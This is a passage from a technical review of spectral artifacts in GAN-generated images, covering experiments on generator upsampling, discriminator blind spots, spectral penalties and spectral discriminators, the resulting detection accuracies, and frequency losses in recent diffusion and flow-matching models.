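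BigGAN's generator therefore responded quickly to the discriminator's gradient. It may still have been unable to make the changes needed to correct its spectrum, as Durall's experiments with small filters suggest for other networks.

Stopping too early also seems a limited explanation for other errors. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used longer training as a control when testing the addition of pretrained networks to a discriminator. On 1.6 million photographs of cats, longer standard training of StyleGAN2 improved FID only from 6.86 to 6.52. Doing the extra training with a second discriminator, built on a pretrained network, improved it to 4.61. The generator could still improve, but it needed different feedback. FID can't show whether the same is true of spectral artifacts.

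### The final discriminator as a detector

The obvious way to test what a discriminator has learned is to have it classify photographs and generated images that were left out of its training. Few researchers have reported such tests on the discriminator of a finished GAN, and most who did were studying overfitting rather than spectra.

Brock and colleagues tested BigGAN's discriminators on training and validation photographs from ImageNet. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50% to 55% of the validation photographs. They had largely memorised the training set. If they had used a reliable trace of the generator, they should have classified the validation photographs as real too, because those lack the trace.

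This is the clearest evidence that a well-trained GAN's own discriminator can be a much worse detector than a separate classifier. However, the test used a fixed threshold. If new photographs scored near the threshold and generated images scored well below it, which is possible, a different threshold would separate them. BigGAN's spectrum also has relatively few regular dots and lines, according to Wang and colleagues, so its discriminator had less of this evidence to use.

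A measure that avoids the fixed threshold comes from work on training GANs with small datasets. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) gives it as

r = (E[D(training)] − E[D(validation)]) / (E[D(training)] − E[D(generated)])

where each term is the discriminator's average output on that kind of image. At r = 0, new photographs score the same as training photographs. At r = 1, they score the same as generated images, so on average the discriminator can tell only whether a photograph was in its training set.

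*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) tracked StyleGAN2's discriminator in this way on subsets of face and cat photographs. Its outputs for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart as it became more confident, while its accuracy on validation images fell. FID began to worsen at about the time the overlap disappeared, and this happened earlier with less data. Kumari and colleagues found the same overfitting with 1,000 face photographs, even after applying a method designed to reduce it. A discriminator built on pretrained features recognised validation photographs more accurately.

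A discriminator that separates its training photographs from generated images may thus be using details specific to those photographs. That would lower its loss but give the generator little information about photographs in general. Memorisation should be less of a problem with a large dataset like the one used to train StyleGAN on faces, so BigGAN's result may not apply there.

Other GANs finish training with a discriminator that can barely tell real samples from generated ones. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) reports a final accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10 and takes it as a sign that training finished properly, but adds that accuracy means little without FID. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019), a thesis on GANs that imitate simulated particle collisions, found that the discriminator was unsure about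 most samples by the 34th pass through the data. It notes that the same uncertainty can occur early on, when both networks are still poorly trained. An undecided discriminator can't be detecting artifacts that the generator then ignores, so if a separate classifier can still tell real images from generated ones, the discriminator has a blind spot.

None of these tests isolates the spectral artifact. The closest is Li's experiment with spliced images, in which a trained discriminator scored a generated image higher when its high frequencies were replaced with a photograph's. The discriminator therefore detected the difference, at least on small images and over fairly wide bands. A similar test on a large GAN such as StyleGAN would replace only the artifact and measure both the discriminator's score and its gradient.

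## What happens when each network is tested on its own

In a full GAN, the generator and discriminator change together, so an error in the images could come from either. To separate them, Schwarz and colleagues trained a generator without a discriminator, using the correct images as targets, and a discriminator without a generator, against images whose pixels could change freely.

### A generator with the correct images as targets

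To test the generator, Schwarz and colleagues paired each of ten images with a fixed list of random numbers and trained the generator to produce the image from its list. The loss was the squared difference between pixels. They used ProGAN's generator with fewer channels and built four versions of similar size with different upsampling methods. One used bilinear interpolation, one used nearest-neighbour copying and one used zero insertion. The fourth used reshaping, which computes four values for every position and arranges them as a two-by-two block.

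One dataset consisted of celebrity faces at 64 by 64 pixels. The other was a toy set in which every image had two narrow frequency bands of equal strength, one at 5% to 15% of the highest frequency and one at 75% to 85%. Unlike photographs, the toy images have strong high frequencies.

The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the full brightness range with the typical error per pixel. At 20 decibels the typical error is 10% of the range, and at 40 decibels it is 1%. The spectral loss in the table is an extra penalty, explained below.

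| Upsampling | Toy images | Toy images, with spectral loss | Faces | Faces, with spectral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 21.1 | 20.9 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 30.7 | 30.7 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| Zero insertion | 38.6 | 38.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Reshaping | 38.6 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 40.9 |

On the toy images, the typical error was about 9% of the brightness range with bilinear upsampling and about 1% with zero insertion. The bilinear generator fitted the high band poorly throughout training. The nearest-neighbour generator learned the low band first and eventually fitted the high band too. With zero insertion or reshaping, the generator learned both bands at about the same speed, but a large error remained at the highest frequencies, where checkerboard patterns appear.

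Interpolation itself therefore biases the generator towards images with little fine detail. Schwarz and colleagues confirmed this by testing the bilinear generator on a single 128 by 128 pixel photograph, both in its original form and with the low frequencies filtered out. The generator produced too little high-frequency content in both cases, even though high frequencies dominated the filtered version.

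This agrees with the frequency-swapping test of Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, in which a GAN with nearest-neighbour upsampling collapsed. The nearest-neighbour generator in Schwarz's test did better, probably because it had activations after its last upsampling step, and activations can create new frequencies. The target band in Schwarz's test also ended below the highest frequency, which nearest-neighbour upsampling sets to zero.

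### Why squared error tolerates a checkerboard

If the generator had the correct pixels to aim for, it is odd that the checkerboard stayed. The explanation is in the loss. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *Supplementary Material for On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, apply Parseval's theorem to the difference between the generated signal x and the target y, with X and Y as their Fourier transforms:

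Σₙ |xₙ − yₙ|² = (1/N) Σₖ |X(k) − Y(k)|²

The loss depends only on the absolute size of the error at each frequency. Suppose a low frequency has amplitude 100 in the target and a high one has amplitude 1. If the generator doubles the high one, the error is 2 − 1 = 1. If it makes the low one 1% too strong, the error is 101 − 100 = 1. Both errors add the same amount to the loss, although one is 100% and the other 1%. Leaving out the high frequency altogether would also add the same amount.

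A ratio of 100 is realistic. At the slope Koch and colleagues measured for photographs of faces, amplitude falls by a factor of 100 when frequency rises about 13-fold, and a 64-pixel image covers a wider range of frequencies than that.

Schwarz and colleagues then added a second loss, the squared difference between the logarithms of the two spectral profiles. A logarithm turns ratios into differences, so doubling the strength of a frequency adds the same amount to this loss whether the frequency was weak or strong. In the example, doubling the weak frequency adds almost 5,000 times as much as the 1% error in the strong one. With this loss, the peak at the top of the spectrum disappeared for both zero insertion and reshaping.

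A generator can therefore learn to cancel the checkerboard if the loss is sensitive to it. The pixel scores changed only modestly, as expected for a correction to a faint pattern. Bilinear upsampling benefited less on the toy images, where its spectrum still lacked high frequencies. Rebuilding a signal that interpolation has nearly removed seems harder for later layers than weakening one that is too strong.

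Durall's autoencoder failed to correct its spectrum with three layers of 3 by 3 filters, even with a spectral penalty. Schwarz's generator succeeded with only two such layers after its last upsampling step, so small filters don't always prevent correction. However, it also had many earlier layers, a different penalty and only ten images to memorise. Since the penalty applied to the profile, which averages over directions, the two-dimensional spectrum could still contain a grid.

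The weakness of squared error also affects newer generators that train without a discriminator. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) examines flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. A model trained with a squared pixel loss produced too much power at low frequencies and up to nearly 60% too little at the highest frequencies. Starting with a logarithmic frequency loss and later switching to the pixel loss sped up training by up to 40%. The frequency loss alone worked well early on but then levelled off.

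In a toy test with one low and one high frequency, Degeorge's group found that a small fully connected network learned the low frequency quickly and never learned the high one. The network had no upsampling layers, so such layers can't be the only cause of a preference for low frequencies. The group does not settle what causes the bias.

### Free pixels against a discriminator

To test the discriminator, Schwarz and colleagues replaced the generator with ten adjustable images. They paired each one with a different target image and gave each pair its own label. Training alternated, as in a normal GAN, between teaching the discriminator to tell target images from adjustable ones and using its gradient to change the adjustable images' pixels directly. Because each label had only one target, only an exact copy was a perfect answer. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore a meaningful score here,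 though it would not be for an ordinary GAN.

The pixels are the parameters, so the Jacobian J drops out of the generator's gradient and only the discriminator's part remains. Pixels that are adjusted directly can form any image, so errors in the result can't come from upsampling, small filters or a generator that fails to respond.

The discriminator was a smaller version of ProGAN's. Schwarz and colleagues compared three kinds of downsampling against a fully connected network, which takes all pixels at once and never reduces the resolution.

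| Discriminator | Toy images | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 16.3 | 25.4 |
| Blurring, then average pooling | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Convolution that skips positions | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| Fully connected, no downsampling | 26.2 | 28.1 |

With the convolutional discriminators, the copies of the faces had typical errors of 5% to 6% of the brightness range. Even the worst generator in the other test stayed below 2% on faces. The discriminator's feedback was evidently much poorer than a direct comparison of pixels.

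In every run, Schwarz and colleagues also checked that the discriminator's raw output approached zero. This corresponds to a probability of 1/2, meaning that the discriminator rated the copies as equally likely to be real or fake while they were still clearly different from their targets. This is the most direct demonstration of a blind spot in these experiments, because there was no generator that could have failed to follow a correct signal.

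In the copies of the toy images, the low and high bands improved at about the same pace with all three kinds of downsampling. The remaining errors were at frequencies where the target had little power, such as those between the two bands. In face images, the high frequencies are the weak ones, so the same tendency looks like an inability to detect fine detail.

The test with the filtered photograph distinguishes these two readings. On their project page, Schwarz and colleagues report that the discriminator guided reconstruction of the original photograph well at low frequencies and poorly at high ones. When they filtered the photograph to weaken its low frequencies, the discriminator did well on the high frequencies, which were now the stronger ones, and struggled with the low ones. If it had a general difficulty with high frequencies, it should have done badly on them both times.

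### From squared error to a discriminator

The earlier calculation with amplitudes of 100 and 1 holds only for squared error, so it does not explain this result. The claim that discriminators neglect weak frequencies is based on the experiment.

Squared error alone would not predict the neglect of weak frequencies when pixels are optimized directly. Plain gradient descent on squared error from a blank image would shrink the error at every frequency by the same factor at each step, so weak frequencies would be as accurate, relative to their strength, as strong ones. Weak frequencies suffer when a network's limited capacity forces it to leave some error, because missing a weak frequency adds little to the total. Directly optimized pixels have no such limit, so the neglect must come from the discriminator's gradient or from noise in the training.

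The penalty that Schwarz and colleagues used to stabilise training may have contributed. Many GANs use such a penalty, which discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output at real images. Suppose it keeps the output from changing by more than 0.01 per unit of distance between images. A difference of size 100 can then change the output by up to 1, but a difference of size 1 can change it by at most 0.01, whatever its frequency. Testing this possible mechanism would require repeating the experiment with different penalty strengths.

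Measurements on complete GANs also suggest that high frequencies are not a problem in themselves. *F-Drop&Match* describes a test that adds a striped pattern of fixed strength to an image, one frequency at a time, and records how much the discriminator's output changes. The discriminators of SNGAN and StyleGAN2 reacted strongly to high frequencies, so they are not generally blind to fine detail. But at the highest frequencies the added pattern is far stronger than a photograph's own content, so the test doesn't show how these discriminators handle weak patterns. It also records only the size of the reaction, and a large reaction can still push the generator in a useless direction.

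### Effects on the three explanations

The experiments show that upsampling determines what a generator produces most easily, and that zero insertion favours checkerboards. But the generators Schwarz and colleagues tested could learn to remove these artifacts when trained with the logarithmic loss. It remains to be explained why adversarial training doesn't produce the same correction.

Changing the upsampling, as Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend, replaces one bias with another. It can avoid a particular excess without making the generator better at matching spectra in general. Interpolation suits photographs, but bilinear upsampling was by far the worst choice on the toy images, which have strong high frequencies.

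The evidence best supports the weak-correction view, though Chen's explanation for it needs changing. The discriminator guided the high band of the toy images as quickly as the low band, which it could not have done if downsampling simply removed high frequencies. Schwarz's discriminator applied three convolutions with activations before its first downsampling step, so it could have turned fine patterns into signals that survive averaging.

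Downsampling still did some damage. The copies had visible artifacts with all three methods, and Schwarz and colleagues report that these vanished with the fully connected discriminator. That network also has no convolutions, so the lack of downsampling may not be the only reason, but another comparison also points to downsampling. The researchers gave an additional discriminator the full two-dimensional Fourier transform of each image. When this network was fully connected, the scores on faces rose to between 46.3 and 53.9. When it was convolutional and downsampled the spectrum, they stayed between 24.9 and 27.5, although it received the same information and had a similar number of parameters. The high scores also show that the free pixels could become almost perfect copies when the feedback was good enough.

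The tests don't show whether the discriminator discards weak frequencies or keeps them but gives them little weight. The success with the high band shows that its architecture can transmit high frequencies, but a pattern that survives downsampling when strong can still disappear when faint, as the checkerboard on top of a picture did in the earlier example.

The small scale of the tests is another limit. A 64 by 64 pixel image passes through four downsampling steps, while a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image passes through eight. The main tests also used networks with fewer channels than the standard ProGAN. With only ten target images, the networks could memorise every one, whereas a real discriminator must learn how much the spectra of photographs vary before it can recognise an abnormal one. Schwarz and colleagues found the same biases when they repeated both toy experiments with other numbers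 of images, so the result doesn't depend on using ten. They also found that the conclusions held in full GAN training, where the spectra remained easy to classify.

### Discriminators trained for other tasks

Later researchers have investigated related questions in networks that restore images or compress sound. In *On the Effectiveness of Spectral Discriminators for Perceptual Quality Improvement* (2023), Luo, Zhu and colleagues studied GANs that enlarge photographs and restore their detail. They trained two discriminators with the same architecture, one on pixels and one on the Fourier transforms of small patches. They then removed a range of frequencies from real photographs, or added noise in that range, and recorded whether each discriminator's score fell, as it should.

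The pixel discriminator was better at detecting missing low frequencies, and the spectral one was better at detecting high-frequency noise. The pixel discriminator could have difficulty with weak differences, since the added noise was slight, while removing low frequencies changes a photograph a great deal. It could also have difficulty with high frequencies. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied the strength and the frequency of the change together.

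Both discriminators scored some of the damaged photographs higher than the originals. Similarly, the discriminator of Real-ESRGAN, a published restoration network, on average scored blurry, noisy enlargements above real photographs, so its feedback was wrong for some images, not just weak. Luo and colleagues suggest that a discriminator learns to recognise the errors its generator makes. If the generator produces too little power in some range, the spectral discriminator learns to penalise missing power there but can fail to penalise added noise.

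Discriminators do not always neglect weak frequencies. In *Scaling Transformers for Low-Bitrate High-Quality Speech Coding*, Parker, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress and reconstruct speech, with a discriminator that received the spectra of short stretches of sound. Late in training, this discriminator became biased towards the noise floor, the faint background beneath the speech. By then the network may have reproduced the strong parts so well that the faint ones were the easiest remaining way to recognise a reconstruction. Parker's group had to rescale the spectra to correct the bias. The neglect of weak frequencies thus seems to depend on the discriminator's input and on how far training has progressed.

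Some theory could explain why faint differences are hard to learn. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes a result showing that simple two-layer networks learn slowly varying functions faster than rapidly varying ones. Frequency here means how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. As Khayatkhoei and Elgammal point out, this is independent of the frequency of a pattern across an image, so the result doesn't imply that a discriminator learns coarse patterns before fine ones.

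If real and generated images are close together, the discriminator's output has to change over a small distance to separate them. A network that learns rapid changes slowly may therefore be slow to detect any faint difference, whether coarse or fine, which is what Schwarz and colleagues observed. But the theoretical result about slow learning assumes a fully connected network and data spread evenly over a sphere, while a GAN's discriminator is convolutional and its training images keep changing. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) takes a step towards a more realistic theory by including the discriminator's architecture. Its results concern the smoothness of the discriminator's output and the convergence of the generated distribution.

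## Whether spectral penalties and extra discriminators remove the artifacts

If the discriminator corrects the spectrum only weakly, one can measure the spectrum separately and use the result in training. Several groups have tried this since 2020. Their methods reduced the artifacts, sometimes by a lot, but retrained classifiers could usually still detect the images, and images with more realistic spectra sometimes looked less realistic.

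### A penalty for missing the average profile

Durall and colleagues add a spectral regularization term to the generator's loss:

L = L_generator + λ · L_spectral

They first average the spectral profiles of 1,000 photographs. During training, they compute the profile of each generated image and compare it with that average, using a cross-entropy at each frequency:

L_spectral = −1/(M/2 − 1) · Σᵢ [rᵢ log gᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − gᵢ)]

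Here M is the image width, rᵢ is the average power of the photographs at frequency i, and gᵢ is the power of the generated image. Dividing each profile by its value at zero frequency keeps rᵢ and gᵢ between 0 and 1. The term is smallest when gᵢ equals rᵢ, and its gradient reaches the generator without passing through the discriminator. Durall and colleagues added three layers of 5 by 5 filters after the last upsampling step, because smaller filters had failed to correct the spectrum in their autoencoder.

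With both changes, the average profiles of four GANs trained on celebrity faces moved close to those of the photographs. But the penalty formula, as written, gives little weight to frequencies with little power. Doubling the power at a frequency where rᵢ is 0.01 adds about 100 times as much to the penalty as doubling it where rᵢ is 0.0001. Squared pixel error also has this weakness, but the logarithmic loss that Schwarz and colleagues used in their generator test does not.

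Results on the penalty's side effects conflict. Durall and colleagues found that it kept FID low and stable, while ordinary versions of the same GANs were unstable or stopped improving. Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, ran Durall's code five times on 64 by 64 pixel faces. In two runs, the generator collapsed to producing little variety before the 200th pass through the data. The other three reached the planned 500 passes. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the penalty improved SNGAN's FID on bedroom photographs from 25.87 to 16.95.

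The effect may depend on the GAN and the dataset. Part of the benefit that Durall and colleagues observed could also come from the extra layers. When Jung and Keuper added those layers to DCGAN without the penalty, its FID improved from 17.7 to 15.3.

### A second discriminator for the profile

Giving every generated image the same spectral target is a problem even when training is stable. Suppose half of all photographs have a strength of 1 at the highest frequency and the other half have a strength of 3. The penalty pushes every generated image towards 2. The averages then match, but a classifier can detect the generated images because no photograph has a strength of 2.

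The spectral profiles of real images vary a lot at high frequencies. Jung and Keuper sorted face photographs into two clusters by the strength of their highest frequency, and the clusters' average profiles clearly differed. They conclude that the photographs do not form a single group around the average. The clustering is weak evidence for two natural groups, since an algorithm set to find two clusters will split any spread-out data in two. But the variation alone makes the average a poor target to use for every image.

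Their alternative is a spectral discriminator that trains alongside the ordinary one. It computes an image's power spectrum, averages it over all directions, and passes the resulting profile through a single layer that outputs a probability. For images n pixels wide, this adds ⌈n/√2⌉ + 1 parameters, which is 47 at a width of 64 and 726 at 1,024. The two discriminators train separately, and the generator's loss is the average of the losses they supply.

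A single layer can't learn the whole distribution of spectra on its own, although Jung and Keuper present it that way. It computes a weighted sum of the profile, so it is a logistic regression. With the standard GAN loss, the gradient at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the average real and generated profiles. If the averages match, zero weights are the best choice, and the output is 1/2 for every image. The layer therefore couldn't distinguish real images from a set of generated images that all had the average real profile. Its advantage over the penalty is that it doesn't push each image towards the average, so the ordinary discriminator can still encourage variety. In practice, Jung and Keuper found that both the average and the spread of the profiles matched almost perfectly.

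The table shows their results for DCGAN on faces. All three versions have the extra 5 by 5 layers. The spectral classifier is a support vector machine that Jung and Keuper retrained on each version's images. The pixel detector is the ResNet-50 that Wang, Zhang and colleagues had trained on ProGAN images.

| Width and version | FID | Accuracy of retrained spectral classifier | Accuracy of pixel detector |
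|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels, no spectral term | 15.3 | 89% | 81% |
| 64 pixels, penalty | 29.9 | 79% | 67% |
| 64 pixels, spectral discriminator | 15.6 | 59% | 66% |
| 128 pixels, no spectral term | 19.9 | 99% | 82% |
| 128 pixels, penalty | 41.9 | 98% | 87% |
| 128 pixels, spectral discriminator | 19.9 | 66% | 81% |
| 256 pixels, no spectral term | 20.1 | 100% | 96% |
| 256 pixels, penalty | 29.8 | 100% | 99% |
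| 256 pixels, spectral discriminator | 20.9 | 89% | 85% |

The spectral discriminator clearly did better than the penalty and barely worsened FID. But its benefit shrank as images got larger, and at 256 pixels the classifier still detected most of the difference. A classifier that wasn't retrained fell to about 50% accuracy for both methods, which would have made the penalty look like a complete success.

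These figures may also overstate how well the spectral discriminator works, because the classifier received the same profiles that the generator was trained to match. The pixel detector is a more independent test, and its accuracy barely changed at 128 pixels.

The experiment is nevertheless strong evidence that the ordinary discriminator does too little to correct the generator's spectrum. Adding the larger filters alone improved DCGAN's FID but made its profiles easier to separate from real ones. When Jung and Keuper then added the 47-parameter discriminator, the same generator produced profiles that were much harder to detect, so it had already been capable of a better spectrum.

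### Giving more weight to images with poor spectra

Chen and colleagues use the profile more cautiously in SSD-GAN. They train a small spectral classifier C on real and generated profiles, then mix its score with that of the ordinary discriminator D:

D_ss(x) = λ · D(x) + (1 − λ) · C(x), with λ = 1/2

Each training step updates C, then the ordinary discriminator D, then the generator. D and the generator both train on the mixed score. As in the checkerboard test, no gradient passes through C, because a profile leaves out too much of the image to guide training. C therefore changes only how much each image counts.

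The weight on each generated image's gradient is 1/(D + C). If two images both have D = 0.2, but C is 0.8 for one and 0.05 for the other, their weights are 1 and 4, so the image with the poorer spectrum counts four times as much. In an ordinary GAN, both would have a weight of 5.

This method helps little when every generated image has the artifact. If the classifier confidently rejects all generated images, C is close to 0 for all of them and the weight returns to the ordinary 1/D. Reweighting helps the generator most when some of its images already have much better spectra than others.

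SSD-GAN improved FID from 4.40 to 4.06 on StyleGAN faces and from 25.87 to 15.17 on SNGAN bedrooms. Combining it with Durall's penalty lowered the bedroom score further, to 10.61. Chen and colleagues found that StyleGAN's average spectrum also moved closer to that of the photographs, except at the corners of the spectrum, which hold the finest patterns. They suggest that image compression had left little information there for the GAN to learn. Dzanic's two-number classifier measures the spectrum at those corners, so an image could improve at most frequencies and still be easy to detect.

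### Attempts that had no effect or broke training

Frank and colleagues tried a second discriminator and a penalty, both based on the cosine transform, but neither improved the results. The spectral term had no effect when they gave it little weight, and when they gave it more, it dominated and training collapsed. They mention these attempts only briefly, without settings or scores, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly they searched the weights in between.

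One possible reason is that their second discriminator was too accurate. Their linear classifier had already separated StyleGAN faces from photographs perfectly using cosine coefficients. A discriminator with that input could become nearly perfect early in training, and Arjovsky and Bottou had shown that this can make training unstable. Jung and Keuper's discriminator receives only a profile and is much easier to fool. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the amount of spectral information.

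### Wavelets, focal losses and alias-free generators

SWAGAN, a 2021 method, trains both the generator and the discriminator on wavelet transforms of images, so the discriminator receives fine detail separately from coarse structure. For example, the transform puts all the contrast in a one-pixel checkerboard into the map of diagonal detail.

The wavelet transform doesn't strengthen faint detail, so a checkerboard with a strength of 0.01 still produces a small diagonal coefficient. Schwarz and colleagues suggest this as a reason wavelets helped only slightly in their tests.

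The focal frequency loss, which Jiang, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares each Fourier coefficient of an output with the same coefficient of a target image and gives more weight to those with the largest current errors. Unlike a loss on the profile, it retains phase and direction. The largest errors tend to be at strong frequencies, so faint ones may get little weight. To counter this, newer versions compress the errors with a logarithm first. The loss also suits image restoration better than it suits an ordinary GAN, because a face generated from random numbers has no matching photograph.

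Alias-free generators such as StyleGAN3 use filters around each nonlinear step instead of changing the loss. These filters remove many unwanted frequencies, but they don't give the generator new information about how its spectrum differs from that of photographs. Corvi and colleagues still found artifacts in StyleGAN3's images.

### The fixes compared in full GAN training

Schwarz and colleagues compared three of these methods on the same GAN, a reduced ProGAN trained from scratch on 15 million images, counting repeats. They retrained Dzanic's type of classifier for each version, so the ideal accuracy would be 50%, which is chance.

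| Method | Faces, 64 pixels: accuracy | Faces: FID | Cats, 128 pixels: accuracy | Cats: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 31.0 | 88% | 106.1 |
| Wavelets | 73% | 39.8 | 74% | 122.5 |
| SSD-GAN's reweighting | 73% | 33.7 | 77% | 119.3 |
| Spectral discriminator | 62% | 31.0 | 62% | 114.6 |

The spectral discriminator worked best on both datasets. Wavelets and reweighting made no difference to the detection of faces, and all three methods worsened FID on cats. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' hope that a better spectrum generally leads to better images.

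Schwarz and colleagues then combined the spectral discriminator with different upsampling methods. The discriminator greatly reduced the peak that zero insertion leaves at the highest frequencies, but a small excess remained. On cats, the classifier's accuracy was 77% with zero insertion and 62% with either nearest-neighbour or bilinear upsampling. In their earlier test, a generator removed the peak completely when the loss compared its profiles with the correct ones. A discriminator gives the generator only a score for how real an image seems, which is a less precise signal.

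For StyleGAN2, they added the spectral discriminator to finished networks and continued training on another 2.5 million images.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces, 1,024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The spectrum improved most where image quality fell most. For dogs, the spectral discriminator removed the high-frequency peak, but FID rose by more than half. For faces, neither the peak nor FID changed much. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that existing architectures face a trade-off between spectral accuracy and image quality. That is plausible, but the extra training could account for some of the change in FID, because they compare the fine-tuned networks with the originals rather than with networks fine-tuned for equally long without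 the spectral discriminator.

Each accuracy comes from only 200 test images, half of them real. The fall from 99% to 94% means the classifier made 12 mistakes instead of 2. That is probably more than chance, but the true fall could be about 1 to 9 percentage points. The fall for dogs, from 184 correct answers to 132, is far too large to be chance. Small differences in the ProGAN results, such as 72% against 73%, could easily be chance.

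The classifier's accuracy can also be misleading. When Schwarz and colleagues repeated the comparison with SNGAN, the classifier was right 59% of the time with wavelets and 58% with the spectral discriminator, although the spectral discriminator had clearly produced better profiles. The classifier fits a simple curve to the end of each profile, and two differently shaped profiles can have similar fitted curves.

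### Averaging before or after the logarithm

Jung and Keuper also fine-tuned StyleGAN2 on faces, with apparently better results. The average generated profile nearly matched the real one, and the total difference fell from 32.3 to 6.0. But Schwarz and colleagues found that the peak at the highest frequencies remained. They traced the disagreement to how each group averaged its profiles, and confirmed this with Jung and Keuper.

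Suppose that, at the highest frequency, nine of ten generated images have a strength of 1 and the tenth has a strength of 1,000. The photographs all have a strength of 1, which is 0 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

- Averaging first gives 100.9, and its logarithm is about 2. The plot shows a peak 100 times as high as the photographs' value.
- Taking logarithms first gives nine zeros and a 3, which average 0.3. The plot shows a peak only twice as high.

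Schwarz and colleagues averaged before taking logarithms, so a few images with very strong peaks could dominate their plot. Jung and Keuper took logarithms before averaging, which comes closer to describing a typical image. Both calculations are correct, and the gap between their results suggests that the strength of the peak varies greatly from one generated image to another.

A classifier works on one image at a time, so neither average determines how easy the images are to detect. The two groups roughly agree on how detectable they are. Jung and Keuper report a "cloaking score", which is 1 when a logistic regression can only guess and 0 when it makes no mistakes. For StyleGAN2, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.24. This corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 95% to 88%, so most of the faces were still detectable from their profiles.

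### Different images with the same profile

A spectral discriminator that receives only an image's profile can't detect changes that leave the profile the same. Two such changes are rotating the image by 90 degrees and shuffling the phases of its waves. Shuffling the phases can turn a face into a cloudy texture. A generator can therefore satisfy the spectral discriminator with images that look nothing like photographs, and only the ordinary discriminator can reject them.

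Schwarz and colleagues found that adding a spectral discriminator can improve the spectrum of images while making the images themselves worse. When they optimized the pixels of toy images directly against a discriminator that blurs before downsampling, adding the spectral discriminator brought the spectral profiles much closer to their targets, but the typical pixel error rose from about 7% of the brightness range to 17%. In the StyleGAN2 experiment on dogs, the generator corrected its spectrum mostly by changing the backgrounds, which made the pictures look worse and left the cause of the artifact in place.

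The profile can still help with patterns that have a direction. Jung and Keuper also compared full two-dimensional spectra, which their discriminator never receives. With their discriminator, the differences from photographs became weaker and lost much of their regular pattern, while strong deviations remained with Durall's penalty.

The full Fourier transform closes this gap, but in Schwarz's pixel test only a fully connected discriminator could make good use of it. Each unit in the first layer of such a network needs a weight for every frequency, so going from 64 to 1,024 pixels per side multiplies the number of these weights by 256.

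Luo and colleagues designed a discriminator for GANs that enlarge photographs. It cuts each image into patches of at least 32 by 32 pixels, computes the full Fourier transform of each patch, and combines the results with a Transformer, a network that can relate any patch to any other. With smaller patches, the discriminator failed to detect high-frequency noise.

They compared the patch-based discriminator with one based on the profile, adding each to four combinations of generator and ordinary discriminator. They measured image quality with LPIPS, which uses a pretrained network's features to compare an output with the original photograph. The patch-based discriminator improved LPIPS in all four cases, while the profile-based one made it worse in three.

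Luo and colleagues also tested whether the discriminators' scores agreed with people's ratings of 10,000 photographs. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings, the patch-based spectral discriminator reached 0.61 on its own. The profile-based one reached −0.23, so it tended to give higher scores to photographs that people rated lower.

A discriminator that sees the full spectrum doesn't replace the ordinary one, though. In Luo's tests on damaged photographs, each kind did better in a different frequency range and both failed in some, so combining them reduces the blind spots but may not remove them all. Luo and colleagues add that matching spectra more closely doesn't always make images look better.

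### Frequency losses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use frequency losses, mostly to train generators whose output can be compared with a known target, such as diffusion and flow-matching models. The usual aim is to sharpen detail rather than to make the images harder to detect as generated.

Researchers disagree about which frequencies need more weight. Degeorge and colleagues use a focal loss on logarithmic errors, which gives more weight to the faint high frequencies. *DeCo* (2025) applies a cosine transform to blocks of 8×8 pixels and takes its weights from the tables JPEG uses to decide how coarsely to store each frequency. These weights favour the frequencies people notice, which makes sense for picture quality but would do little to correct a faint artifact that only a classifier can detect.

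They also disagree about when to apply such a loss. Degeorge and colleagues use theirs early and then return to the pixel loss. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes the reverse, a wavelet loss with a weight of 0.1 that starts only in the final high-resolution stage, after the model has learned coarse structure. That loss applies to a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder later turns into pixels, so it can't correct any pattern that the decoder's upsampling adds. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) reports that splitting the error into five levels of wavelet detail recovered high frequencies much better than using one level, for generators that work in very few steps.

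Where GAN training is still used, it is often combined with spectral losses. *Log Focal Frequency Loss for Bioimage Restoration* (2026) combines a discriminator with pixel, feature and frequency losses. For noisy images, the frequency loss compares the pixels' spectra, and for blurred ones it compares the spectra of a pretrained network's features. In audio, *Woosh* (2026) describes a sound-effects model trained with eight discriminators and a spectral loss at seven time scales. Three discriminators receive spectra with the phases included, split into five frequency bands. The other five process the sound at fixed periods of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 samples, which should help them detect regularly repeating artifacts.

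Newer architectures can still leave a regular grid that a discriminator doesn't fully remove. In *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to enlarge photographs in a single step. Its generator processes an image in patches and left a pattern that repeated at the patch spacing. The researchers chose a convolutional discriminator because they expected it to be sensitive to such patterns, but it removed them only partly.

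After 40,000 training steps, they added a loss and trained for another 20,000. The loss compares the distributions of strengths and phases in the Fourier transforms of a pretrained network's features. The grid became much fainter in their example images and in the generator's internal features. Those examples are their main evidence that the loss removes the grid, and they did not retrain a classifier to detect any remaining traces.

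## Whether other generators and stronger discriminators avoid the problem

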